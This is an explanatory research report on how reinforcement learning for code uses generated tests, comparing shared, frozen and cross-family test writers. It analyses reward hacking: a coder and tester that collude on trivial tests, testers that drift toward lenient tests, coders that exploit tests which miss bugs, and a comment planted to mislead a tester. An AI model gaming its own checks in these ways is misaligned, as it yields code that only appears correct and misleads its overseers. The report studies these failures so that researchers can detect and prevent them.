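# Frozen, separately trained and cross-family test generators in reinforcement learning for code

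## What does it mean to separate the test writer from the model being rewarded?

In reinforcement learning for code, a language model attempts a programming task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Tests run on each attempt determine whether it succeeded. The simplest unit tests call a program with a chosen input and compare the result with an expected output.

Good tests are scarce because a thorough set takes a person a lot of time to write. Even carefully curated benchmarks usually have three to five test cases per question, according to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers therefore let a language model write the tests too.

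Reinforcement learning with generated tests involves two jobs. The coder writes programs and is the model that training rewards (reinforcement learning papers usually call it "the policy"). The tester writes the tests. One model can do both jobs. A generated-test reward is computed from how many of the tester's tests a program passes. Its weakness is that the coder and tester can come to agree more without the code becoming more correct, which this report calls co-adaptation. Separating the two models is the natural remedy, but "separate" can mean at least five things, and a system can be separate in one sense without being separate in the others.

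### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The training software draws a task from a dataset, usually a description in English plus the name and arguments of the function to write.
2. The coder samples several programs for the task. Sampling is random, so the programs differ.
3. The tester writes several tests.
4. A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment for running untrusted code, executes every program on every test. This gives a table with one row per program and one column per test, and each cell holds a pass or a fail.
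5. Each row turns into a reward for that program. The reward may be the share of tests passed, or 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise.
6. A learning algorithm changes the coder's weights so that programs with better rewards become more likely. In most of this literature the algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), samples 16 programs and 16 tests per task. If the tester is also learning, its reward comes from the columns of the same table of results, since each column records which programs passed a given test.

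### One task, four programs, three tests

Suppose the coder must write a program that takes a list of whole numbers with at least two different values and returns the second-largest distinct value. For [5, 5, 3], the right answer is 3 because the two fives count once. The coder samples four programs. Program A removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second value from the top, which is correct. Program B does the same without removing duplicates, so it fails whenever the largest value appears more than once. Program C returns the largest value. Program D deletes every copy of the largest value and returns the largest remaining value, which is also correct.

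The tester writes three tests, shown here as input → expected output.

| Program | Test 1: [1, 2, 3] → 2 | Test 2: [5, 5, 3] → 3 | Test 3: [4, 4, 1] → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail |
| B (subtly wrong) | pass | fail | pass |
| C (plainly wrong) | fail | fail | pass |
| D (correct) | pass | pass | fail |

Test 1 is correct but weak, because C fails it but B passes. Test 2 is strong. Test 3 has the wrong expected output (it should be 1) because it ignores the word "distinct", as B does. The CURE paper opens with a similar set of three tests, one wrong, one naive and one good. It also points out that writing a good test is often much easier than solving the task, which is why people expect this approach to work. For example, you can see that the answer for [5, 5, 3] is 3 without an algorithm.

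A false accept is a wrong program that passes the tests. B would be one if the tester had written only Test 1. A false reject is a correct program that fails because a test is wrong, as A and D do on Test 3, which also causes a false accept. Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives.

Discrimination is how much more often correct programs pass than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure it with Youden's J, a statistic from decision theory:

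J = (share of correct programs that pass) − (share of wrong programs that pass)

J runs from 1 for a perfect check, through 0 for a useless one, to −1 for one that gets every program wrong. On the four programs above, Test 1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, Test 2 scores 1 and Test 3 scores −1. J depends on the pool of programs as well as the test, so removing C from the pool lowers Test 1's J to 0. A frozen tester can lose discrimination in this way as the coder's mistakes change, which is called staleness.

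Other papers report the same information using different measures. *CodeContests+* (2025) and *AetherCode* (2025) treat a whole set of tests as one classifier, and report the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of wrong programs it rejects. J is the sum of these two shares minus 1. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Comparisons of precision can mislead, because precision rises when the coder writes more correct programs, even if the tests' error rates don't change.

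The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality, so *AetherCode* drops it as a measure. If a program must pass every test, adding Test 2 rejects an incorrect program that Test 1 alone accepts, but adding Test 3 as well makes all four programs fail.

### From rewards to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the sampled group as the yardstick. Each program receives an advantage:

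advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in a program gets the same advantage. The update makes programs with positive advantages more likely and programs with negative ones less likely. Here is how the update affects the four programs under different choices of test.

| Tests in the reward | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
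|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Test 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| Test 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| All three, share passed | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| All three, all or nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(The standard deviation here divides by four. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention; dividing by three would shrink the numbers and leave the signs alone.)

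Under Test 1 alone, the faulty program B is encouraged exactly as much as the correct programs. I expect the fourth row to surprise people. The wrong test completely cancels the strong one, so the coder would learn the same thing from all three tests as from the weak test alone.

In the last row every program earns the same reward, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero here, which implementations avoid by adding a small constant to the standard deviation or setting a minimum for it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely cited variant of GRPO that discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. That saves computation but doesn't show why the rewards were equal. Four passes may mean four correct programs or tests so weak that any program would pass.

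For rewards of 0 or 1, Rad and colleagues derive that the expected advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. For Test 1, this is 0.5 divided by 0.433, or about 1.15, which matches the gap between the correct programs' average advantage of +0.58 and the wrong programs' average of −0.58. So J pushes the coder towards correct programs on average when it is positive and away from them when it is negative.

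But J is an average, so it can be positive while B still gains, as happens under Test 1. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of how a program is written, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the program. A coder can learn to trigger a systematic error. Any program that skips the duplicate check will pass Test 1, and GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

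### The choices that "separation" covers

One way to separate the test writer from the coder is to give each its own weights. In shared-weights self-play, which CURE uses, one model writes both the code and the tests under different prompts, so training it for one task also changes how it does the other. Code-A1 argues that a single model can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code, so it keeps two sets of weights. Both of its models still start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of one model).

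A tester that is a separate model from the coder can be frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the coder trains, or co-trained, meaning its weights are updated during that training too, as in Code-A1. A tester that shares weights with the coder can't be frozen, because training the coder changes those weights.

A co-trained tester also needs its own reward, and the options differ a great deal. If all correct programs pass a test, CURE rewards the test according to how many wrong programs fail it. If even one correct program fails the test, the reward is negative, in proportion to the number of wrong programs that pass. In the example, this gives +1 for Test 1, +2 for Test 2 and −2 for Test 3. A simpler rule that rewarded any test passed by all correct programs would score Tests 1 and 2 the same, and the CURE paper warns that such a rule encourages trivial tests. Code-A1 gives the two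 models opposing rewards, with the coder rewarded more for passing tests and the tester rewarded more when the program fails. Rewarding failure alone would favour tests that no program can pass, so half of the tester's reward depends on its tests being valid.

The tester and coder can also differ in origin. A cross-family tester comes from a different developer's model line than the coder, as when one of Meta's Llama models writes tests for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A larger or newer Qwen model would not count. The hope is that models with different training histories make different mistakes, so the tester is less likely to write Test 3 for a coder that writes B.

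The last choice is what goes into the tester's prompt. In black-box testing, the tester gets only the task. In white-box testing, it also gets the program under test and can target that program's weaknesses. For example, a tester that reads B and notices the missing duplicate check can try [5, 5, 3]. White-box testing can also make rewards harder to compare during training. In Code-A1, the tester writes fresh tests for each sampled program, so programs in the same GRPO group are graded partly on different tests, and one may get a lower reward because its tests were harder. Code-A1 also keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed and uses it for all programs answering the same question, so part of the grading is the same for each.

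The table sets out some of the combinations. The first three rows describe real training runs and the others are possible designs.

| Arrangement | Weights | Tester during coder's training | Tester's reward in that run | Family | Tester's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, main run | shared | co-trained | telling correct programs from wrong ones | same | task only |
| CURE, label-free run | separate | frozen | none | same | task only |
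| Code-A1 | separate | co-trained | valid tests that the program fails | same | task and program |
| Frozen copy of the coder | separate | frozen | none | same | either |
| Frozen tester from another developer | separate | frozen | none | different | either |
| Co-trained tester from another developer | separate | co-trained | any of the above | different | either |

A test writer can be unaffected by the coder's training and still share its mistakes. For example, training can't shift the tests of a frozen copy of the coder towards the coder's programs, but the copy began as the same model. If that model tends to overlook the word "distinct" in a problem statement, the copy will keep overlooking it.

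### Where the right answers come from

Whether a training run uses a standard of correct behaviour from outside the two models can matter more than everything in that table. This standard may be a set of ground-truth tests, which are supplied with the task and treated as correct, or a reference solution, which is a program treated as correct and used to check or supply expected outputs. Either can prevent or hide the problem that separation is supposed to solve.

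In CURE's main run, one model writes both the code and the tests, but its reward for code counts only the ground-truth tests that a program passes. The model earns a separate reward for its tests, so it could not raise its coding reward by writing weaker ones. The run's good coding scores are therefore not evidence that it is safe to reward code for passing generated tests when the same model writes both.

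Code-A1 does use the generated tests in the coder's reward, but it first checks them against a reference solution. The training software runs each test's input through the reference, discards inputs that crash or repeat, and replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference's own. This would change Test 3 to [4, 4, 1] → 1, making it a second strong test, but leave Test 1 unchanged. The check therefore prevents false rejects but not weak tests, which the tester's reward has to discourage.

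CURE's label-free run uses no ground-truth tests in the coder's reward. A 4-billion-parameter tester writes the tests, and a separate Qwen model learns from them. But that tester was trained in an earlier CURE run that did use ground-truth tests. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use CURE to illustrate that doing without reference code is different from doing without reference supervision. They recommend recording what information was available at training, generation and final evaluation for each experimental variant, since two runs in the same paper can differ.

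The reliability of a reference solution also depends on who wrote it. If the reference for the example task were program B, the same repair step would change the expected output of Test 2, the one strong test in the set, to 5.

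## How can tests weaken when one model writes both the code and the tests?

In shared-weights self-play, one model writes both the programs and the tests that may grade them. The tests can weaken in at least three ways that need different remedies, though researchers tend to describe them as a single problem, under names such as "self-collusion" or "permissiveness collapse". First, training may reward the code and the tests jointly, so the model can increase its reward by writing easy tests. Second, the tester may have its own reward that favours lenient tests, regardless of the coder's reward. Third, the model may misread the task and make the same mistake in the program and the test, which can happen even if no reward encourages it.

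Tests can weaken in any of these ways without shared weights, because two separate models can be trained on the same reward and two copies of one model can misread a problem in the same way.

### When easy tests pay for the code

Wang and colleagues make the collusion argument most explicitly in the Code-A1 paper. They argue that a model that can read its own program while testing it will write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code offsets the penalty for weak testing. This trade-off can be calculated from their reward formulas.

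Leave aside Code-A1's list of previously failed tests. Let p be the share of generated tests that the program passes, and v the share of tests that are valid, meaning that they run, don't repeat each other and state the right expected output. The rewards are then

coder's reward = p

tester's reward = 0.5v + 0.5(1 − p)

In Code-A1 these rewards go to two different models. If one model received both and training added them up, it would get

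total = 0.5 + 0.5v + 0.5p

The total rises with p. Suppose the program passes 60% of the tests, and the model then switches to trivial tests that the program always passes. The tester's reward falls by 0.2 and the coder's rises by 0.4, so the model comes out 0.2 ahead. It would probably do better than that, because the right output for a trivial input is easy to state and v should therefore rise as well. If v also went up by 0.4, the tester's reward wouldn't fall at all. (Bringing back the list of failed tests halves the 0.2 and the 0.4 but leaves their ratio alone.)

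Changing the weights doesn't fix a joint reward. Here, passes count fully for the coder and only half against the tester. If (1 − p) had full weight, p would cancel out of the total and only validity would matter, which would give the model another reason to write easy tests. With a weight above 1, the total would rise when the program fails, so the model would be rewarded for writing bad code.

The argument so far assumes that training adds the two rewards together, but the main self-play systems don't. In CURE, Wang and colleagues compare programs only with other programs and tests only with other tests, then update the shared model on each group in turn, so a sampled test gets no direct credit for what the coder gains. Comparing two sets of fully valid tests for the same program shows that this difference reverses the outcome.

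| Tests | Tester's reward alone | Coder's and tester's rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (program passes 60%) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Trivial (program passes 100%) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tests that GRPO makes more likely | strict | trivial |

The coder's gain of 0.4 can also disappear. Black-box testing can use the same tests for every program written for a task, so if the tests are trivial, all the programs get full marks. Every advantage is then zero, so these tests waste the batch but don't push the coder towards wrong programs. Tests that only some wrong programs pass, like Test 1 in the earlier example, are more harmful.

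Collusion in the strict sense therefore requires that the coder's reward also train the test writing. The simplest way this can happen is for the model to write the program and its tests in a single rollout (one sampled answer). GRPO would then give easy tests the same credit as the program that passes them.

White-box testing creates a different problem in the coder's training. Each program in a group can face different tests, so GRPO would favour programs whose bugs are hard for the tester to spot. This is an inference from how the rewards work, not a reported finding. It would apply to a separate tester as much as to a shared one.

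Training a shared model to write programs also affects its tests, but nothing in the rewards determines whether they get easier or harder.

A literature search found no study that directly measures how often collusion happens in practice. Code-A1's self-play baseline doesn't measure it either, because Wang and colleagues hid the program from the test-writing prompt to prevent collusion. Their comparison has no run in which one model writes tests while seeing its own code. To support their claim about collusion, they cite a 2024 study of reward tampering by Denison and colleagues, which is about models interfering with their own reward, not about a coder and a tester training together.

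In the baseline that was actually run, the shared model became better at testing. Its mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced bugs that its tests catch, rose at all three model sizes when it could sample five tests, including from 51.25% to 55.57% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A reference solution was available to check the tests during that training, so this is weak evidence about what would happen without one.

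Researchers could probably measure collusion directly by running white-box self-play twice, once with a joint reward and once with separate rewards, and saving the tester at intervals. Each saved tester would write tests for a fixed set of programs known to be right or wrong. If false accepts rose only in the run with the joint reward, that would be good evidence of collusion. Liang and colleagues recommend similar precautions for evaluating test generators in general: freeze the tester, use held-out tasks, and take the faulty programs from independent sources and other model families.

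### When the tester's own reward favours lenient tests

A tester can learn to write weak tests even when it isn't rewarded for the coder's success. The usual cause is a reward for validity, such as one point for any test that all the correct programs pass. The tester predicts the right output more reliably for easy inputs, so it earns more reward by choosing them.

In the earlier second-largest-value task, program B ignores duplicates. Suppose the tester gets the answer right 95% of the time for [1, 2, 3] and 75% of the time for [5, 5, 3]. The validity reward then averages 0.95 for the easy input and 0.75 for the hard one, although only the hard one catches B.

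As in the earlier example, CURE's reward is 1 for a correct test on the easy input and 2 for one on the hard input. If the tester mistakenly gives the largest value as the answer, it loses the same amount instead. The average reward is now 0.90 for the easy input and 1.00 for the hard one, so the tester does better by choosing the hard input. If its accuracy on the hard input fell below 72.5%, CURE's reward, too, would favour the easy input.

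Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a simple model of one correct program competing with one wrong program on a generated test. It uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that the test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct program then wins outright when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). The wrong program wins when the test is wrong and it passes anyway, with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

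μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Under these assumptions, μ equals J, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, averaged over the generated tests. The CURE paper proves that if μ is positive, adding tests makes the correct program increasingly likely to get the higher total. With m tests, the chance that it doesn't is at most exp(−μ²m/8). If μ is negative, the wrong program becomes almost certain to get the higher total as tests are added.

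The formula also shows that a tester rewarded only for validity can get the highest possible reward with a μ of 0. This happens when it writes only correct tests that all code passes, so that p_u = 1 and p_01 = 1.

To compare the two rewards, the CURE team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each.

| Tester's reward | Wrong programs passing correct tests (p_01) | Wrong programs passing wrong tests (p_00) |
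|---|---|---|
| 1 if all correct programs pass, otherwise 0 | 42.2% | 14.7% |
| The reward derived from μ | 36.5% | 9.1% |

The derived reward did moderately better on both counts. If we assume for illustration that 80% of the tests were correct in both runs, μ would be about 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with the derived one. Even with the simple reward, wrong programs failed more than half of the correct tests, so after 100 steps the tests were still far from accepting every program. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it doesn't show whether the simple reward weakened the tests or just improved them less.

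In Code-A1, when Wang and colleagues rewarded the tester for validity alone, it converged on trivial tests, and the coder's rewards became inflated. Using separate weights for the tester and the coder did not prevent this.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, tackle the same problem with a reward from information theory. Their system, CoVer, uses one model as both coder and tester. For each task the model writes 16 programs, and the ground-truth tests give each one a score y, the share of those tests that it passes. A generated test then earns the mutual information between its own results and these scores:

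I = Σ P(e, y) × log [P(e, y) / (P(e) × P(y))]

Here e is either pass or fail, P(e, y) is the share of the 16 programs with result e and score y, and the sum runs over all combinations of e and y. Mutual information measures how much you learn about a program's score by finding out whether it passed the test. If every program passes, you learn nothing. P(pass) is 1 and P(pass, y) equals P(y), so every logarithm is log 1, which is 0. A test that every program fails earns 0 for the same reason.

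Mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlation, so a test that only bad programs pass would also count as informative. CoVer therefore rewards a test only when passing it correlates with a higher score.

In one example from the paper, the task is to count the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M. Eight of the 16 programs were correct. The model wrote a test for N = 3 and M = 12 with the expected answer 18. All eight correct programs and one wrong program passed it, and the test earned a reward of 0.685. All 16 programs passed the model's test for N = 1 and M = 1, which earned 0. Both tests are valid, so a reward for validity alone would have given them the same score.

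A false accept lowers the reward surprisingly little, though. A test that split the correct and wrong programs perfectly would have received log 2, or about 0.693, so accepting one wrong program reduced the reward by less than 0.01. The reduction is small because the score is graded, and the reward therefore also depends on how well the test distinguishes one partly working program from another. If y were 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones, the test with the false accept would have received about 0.50.

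The graded score is still useful early in training, when hardly any program passes all the ground-truth tests. A yes-or-no score would then be the same for nearly every program, so no test could get much reward.

### When the program and the test contain the same misreading

A model that overlooks the word "distinct" may write both program B and Test 3, which expects 4 for [4, 4, 1]. No reward encouraged this mistake, and running the program against the test doesn't reveal it because both contain it.

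Training can then make the problem worse. Suppose every test input has a duplicated largest value, and a share q of the tests contains the misreading and the rest are correct. Program B passes a share q of the tests and a correct program passes 1 − q. If q is 0.4, the correct program gets the higher generated-test reward and training helps remove the mistake. If q is 0.6, program B gets the higher reward and GRPO makes the misreading more common. In CURE's terms, p_01 is 0 and p_00 is 1, so μ is 1 − 2q, which becomes negative when more than half the tests are wrong. Adding inputs without duplicates would shrink the gap between the two programs' rewards but wouldn't change which is higher.

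Wang and colleagues say in the CURE paper that counting passed tests usually works because wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs. The exceptions they list are inaccurate tests, ambiguous problem statements and tasks with only two possible answers. Their ablation gives a rough idea of how often this happens with a single model, with wrong programs passing wrong tests 9.1% to 14.7% of the time. Some of these passes will be coincidences, because a wrong program and a wrong test often agree by luck on yes-or-no tasks.

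Running the code doesn't expose a misreading shared by the code and the tests, because execution only shows what the program does. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to read "at most n" as "less than n". Answers computed by running the model's own programs repeated the mistake on every task they audited. The tasks involved predicting a program's output, where the answer key is the equivalent of a test.

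Similar problems arise when people use generated tests to choose between finished programs, without any training. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) attributes part of the unreliability of self-generated tests to blind spots inherited from the model that wrote them. As a partial remedy, *CoSPlay* (2026) replaces tests that very few programs pass, in case a faulty program is passing a faulty test. It takes more care with tests that no program passes, since they may expose a bug that all the programs share.

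This helps when only a minority of the programs contain the misreading. When most of them do, the tests that agree with them have the most support, and CoSPlay uses well-supported tests to repair the remaining programs.

### Could a better reward make separate weights unnecessary?

One model could plausibly write both the code and the tests without weakening the tests, because a joint reward is avoidable. CURE and CoVer each keep a single model but replace the validity reward with a reward for catching wrong programs, and both report better coding. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt across five benchmarks.

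| Model | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct before training | 30.18 | 35.82 |
| CoVer without the tester role | 33.51 | not reported |
| CURE | 34.52 | 42.14 |
| CoVer | 35.94 | 42.90 |

Nunez and Najafirad also trained CoVer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the average from 19.38 to 28.31, so the gains aren't limited to Qwen. The ranking of CURE and CoVer is less certain. A second CoVer run at 7B averaged 35.33, which narrows the gap, and the two papers' evaluations used different numbers of CodeContests and CodeForces problems.

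Training CoVer only as a coder gained 3.33 points, and adding the tester role gained another 2.43. The coder's reward was the same in both runs and ignored the generated tests, so the extra gain must have come through the shared weights, presumably because learning to write tests also made the model better at writing programs. Two separate models would lose that benefit. Extra computation may explain part of the extra gain, since the full run took 72 GPU-hours and the coder-only run took 46.

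CoVer's reward also seems to matter. Replacing it with a simpler pass-based reward lowered the average to 33.91. However, the paper defines the simpler reward in two ways. The main text gives a test one point if all correct programs pass it, while the appendix sets the reward to the share of all programs that pass, correct or not. The appendix version would give the highest reward to a test that accepts every program.

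Either way, 33.91 is above the coder-only result by less than the difference between two runs of CoVer. A lenient tester reward apparently made the tester role useless without making the coder worse.

This is expected, because CoVer, like CURE's main run, rewards the coder only on ground-truth tests. Both systems also use those tests to reward the tester. CoVer's coding scores, like CURE's, therefore show that one set of weights can learn both jobs, but not that the model's own tests can safely grade its code. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without ground-truth tests to future work, and say that it would have to deal with permissiveness collapse and "coordinated hallucinations" between the two roles.

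CoVer's finished tests are useful but far from complete. On problems held out from training, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct, compared with 4.2% of those that passed three or fewer. About one in eight of the programs that passed every test was therefore incorrect.

The paper works through one such failure. The task involves two lists, A and B, with an operation that copies one to the other. The faulty program does this with A = B, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, so later changes to one also change the other. To catch this, a test has to copy a list, change one of the two and then query the other. The generated tests used operation sequences that were too short and never did all three in that order. The program passed all 16 generated tests but failed four of the eight ground-truth tests.

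*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward without ground-truth tests. One model writes both programs and tests, and a selection rule picks out a group of programs and tests that agree with one another. Programs in the group get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A test earns a point if a program chosen at random from the group passes it.

The ZeroCoder paper points out that the test "assert True", which can never fail, would earn this point. The reward therefore also includes a mutation score. A tool makes small changes to the chosen program, and the test earns more for each altered version that fails it. The mutation score's weight rises from 1 to 1.5 during training so that the tester learns to write valid tests first and demanding ones later.

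This is a sensible defence against trivial tests, but it protects less against misreadings shared by the code and the tests, because the chosen program is only presumed to be correct. If it is program B, the test that expects 4 for [4, 4, 1] earns the point for agreement and may also catch altered versions of B. A correct test whose input repeats the largest value doesn't earn that point.

Even so, the results suggest that a single model need not collapse when its own tests determine its reward. Without any labelled data, ZeroCoder improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by 14.5% on code generation and 15.6% on test generation. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 45.8% of problems solved would count as 14.5%.

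Fan and colleagues found a problem that grows during training, which they call selector drift. The selection rule has built-in assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, and these become less accurate as the model changes, so the rewards get noisier. To correct this, they recalibrate the rule during training with as few as ten labelled problems. With recalibration, the gains rose to 21.6% and 24.3%, which they describe as competitive with training on ground-truth tests.

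## What does freezing the tester prevent, and what does it leave open?

ZeroCoder needs recalibrating because its coder and tester both change during training. If the tester is frozen, only the coder changes, so rewards can't train the tester to write easier tests.

Freezing the tester rules out collusion with the coder and stops a validity reward from making the tests more trivial while the coder trains. But if the tester had already learned to write trivial tests from such a reward, it will keep writing them once frozen. The tester and coder can also still misread a problem in the same way.

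Freezing also makes the coder's reward easier to interpret. A frozen tester that sees only the task would give a particular program the same average score at step 1 and step 300. A sustained rise in the coder's reward must therefore come from changes in its programs, whereas with a co-trained tester it could also come from easier tests.

White-box testing weakens this guarantee because the tester's prompt includes the program, so the coder can influence the tests even though the tester's weights are frozen. For example, a misleading comment such as "duplicates already removed" might lead the tester to skip the one input that would expose program B. This possibility is inferred from the set-up and is not a reported finding.

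### What the coder can still learn from a fixed tester

The coder keeps training after the tester is frozen, so it can still learn to write incorrect code that the tester accepts. How bad this gets depends on which mistakes the tester makes.

Suppose that in the second-largest-value task, the coder starts out writing a correct program (A or D) 40% of the time, program B 20% of the time and program C 40% of the time. In the simplest model of training, the programs with the highest reward eventually replace all the others, and programs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. The coder then ends up as follows.

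| Tests the frozen tester writes | Best-rewarded programs | Tests passed at the end | Correct programs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | A and D | 100% | 100% |
| Test 1 | A, B and D | 100% | 67% |
| Tests 1 and 3 | B | 100% | 0% |

The final reward is perfect in every row, so it tells you nothing about which row you are in.

Under Test 1, the coder goes from 40% correct to 67% and then stops improving. Training removes program C, and program B takes a proportional share of the space C leaves, so B makes up a third of the accepted programs both before and after training. In this model, the coder hasn't learned to exploit the test. The result in the last row is much worse. Only B passes both tests there, so training eliminates the correct programs even though the tester never changed.

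Training may change how often a real coder writes one program relative to another that earns the same reward, because what it learns on one task affects how it handles others. If leaving out the duplicate check is easier and earns full marks on many tasks, the coder could learn to leave it out more generally. The share of false accepts among rewarded programs would then grow during training. A researcher who wants to know whether a coder is learning to exploit a fixed tester should therefore track that share as well as the reward.

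A similar problem came up earlier with reward models, neural networks that score answers in place of tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a fixed reward model. Its scores kept rising, while those of a second model, standing in for human judgement, rose and then fell. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who deliberately added errors to the checking of arithmetic answers. They found that systematic false accepts, unlike random ones, could make training stall or collapse, and that the pattern of the errors mattered more than their rate.

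### Stored tests and fresh tests

A frozen tester can write tests for each task before training starts, and the training software reuses them whenever the task comes up. Alternatively, it can write new tests at every step. The tester's weights are fixed in both cases, but a gap in the tests lasts much longer when the tests are stored.

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a particular bug, independently of the others, and the reward uses 16 tests. The chance that all 16 miss the bug is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%. Stored tests are generated once per task and then reused, so on about 18.5% of the tasks where the bug can occur, the faulty program gets full marks every time.

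With fresh tests, the tester generates a new set on each visit to the task. The faulty program still passes 18.5% of the time, but its chance of passing ten times in a row is only about one in 20 million. The average rate of false accepts is the same under both arrangements. But with fresh tests, assuming they don't wrongly reject the correct program, it earns more reward than the faulty one on every task in the long run, so there is always some incentive in training that favors it.

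Zhang similarly distinguishes errors that recur from errors that average out. Plesner and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang cites, found that randomly flipping up to 15% of pass-or-fail verdicts does little harm to training, provided the flips are redrawn each time. A stored test that misses a bug, however, will miss it on every attempt.

With stored tests, the coder can also learn answers to specific inputs. It never sees the tests, but a program that handles a stored input as a special case keeps earning reward for as long as the set stays the same. With fresh tests, the special case stops earning reward unless the tester keeps generating the same input, which is quite likely for easy inputs such as [1, 2, 3].

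Sampling fresh tests from a frozen tester helps expose a bug that each test has a 10% chance of catching, but not a bug that the tester never tests for. It also doesn't help when the tester gives the wrong expected output every time an input contains duplicates.

Stored tests have practical advantages, too. The tester runs once per task instead of at every step, and people can inspect the tests or check them against a reference solution before training. A compromise would be to store a large pool of tests and use a random selection at each step. In the example, all the tests in a pool of 100 would miss the bug in only about one in 38,000 tasks. The real risk would be higher because tests that one model writes for the same task tend to resemble each other, so their misses aren't independent.

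### What happened when a coder trained on a leaky test suite

Zhang measured how recurring false accepts affect a coder. The experiment used fixed test suites rather than a frozen generator, so its results tell us most about stored tests. Zhang preregistered the main measurements and the size of difference that would matter before collecting the results.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. In one arm, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from the extra tests in MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 machine-generated tests per task. Both arms used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation, and each had five runs of 400 steps.

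About 15% of the rewarded programs in the first arm passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Some of these 2,821 programs were correct and failed only because an extra test was faulty or used an input that the task didn't allow. Zhang therefore classified all of them under written rules, with a human ruling on the rules for individual tasks, and judged 47.57% to be wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks.

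Roughly 7% of all rewarded programs were verified as wrong, but that figure depends heavily on the rules for judging disputed passes. Under the first version of those rules, 68.84% of the disputed passes counted as wrong, and the share fell as Zhang found more cases where the extra tests were at fault. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and got 45.37% for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, though the Llama figure was audited least thoroughly.

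Disputed passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the estimated trend was compatible with zero. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Zhang then ran new 800-step experiments with those two models and again detected no growth. The DeepSeek result is more convincing, because the Llama experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

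The simple model predicts this for Test 1, where training removes the programs that fail and does not change the mix of accepted programs. Two other findings support this interpretation.

Before training anything, Zhang could predict where the disputed passes would occur. Zhang had the untrained coder write 16 programs for each task and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of disputed passes during training. On tasks that this check flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

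Second, the models were already making the same mistakes before training. To check 11 recurring wrong outputs, Zhang sampled new programs from the three models as they were before training. Among the samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 9 of the 11 were at least as common as after training. Zhang also found no sign that the coder had settled on a particular trick. For the largest recurring error, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, and a search for typical signs of test cheating found none.

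The lack of growth is notable because the reward sometimes pushed training in the wrong direction. In about 12% to 14% of GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a disputed pass, so the update encouraged only disputed passes.

Training on the leaky suite hardly reduced coding ability. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the coder trained on the stronger suite was ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Yet the coder trained on the leaky suite had earned 8.37 points more reward, so its training reward overstated its ability.

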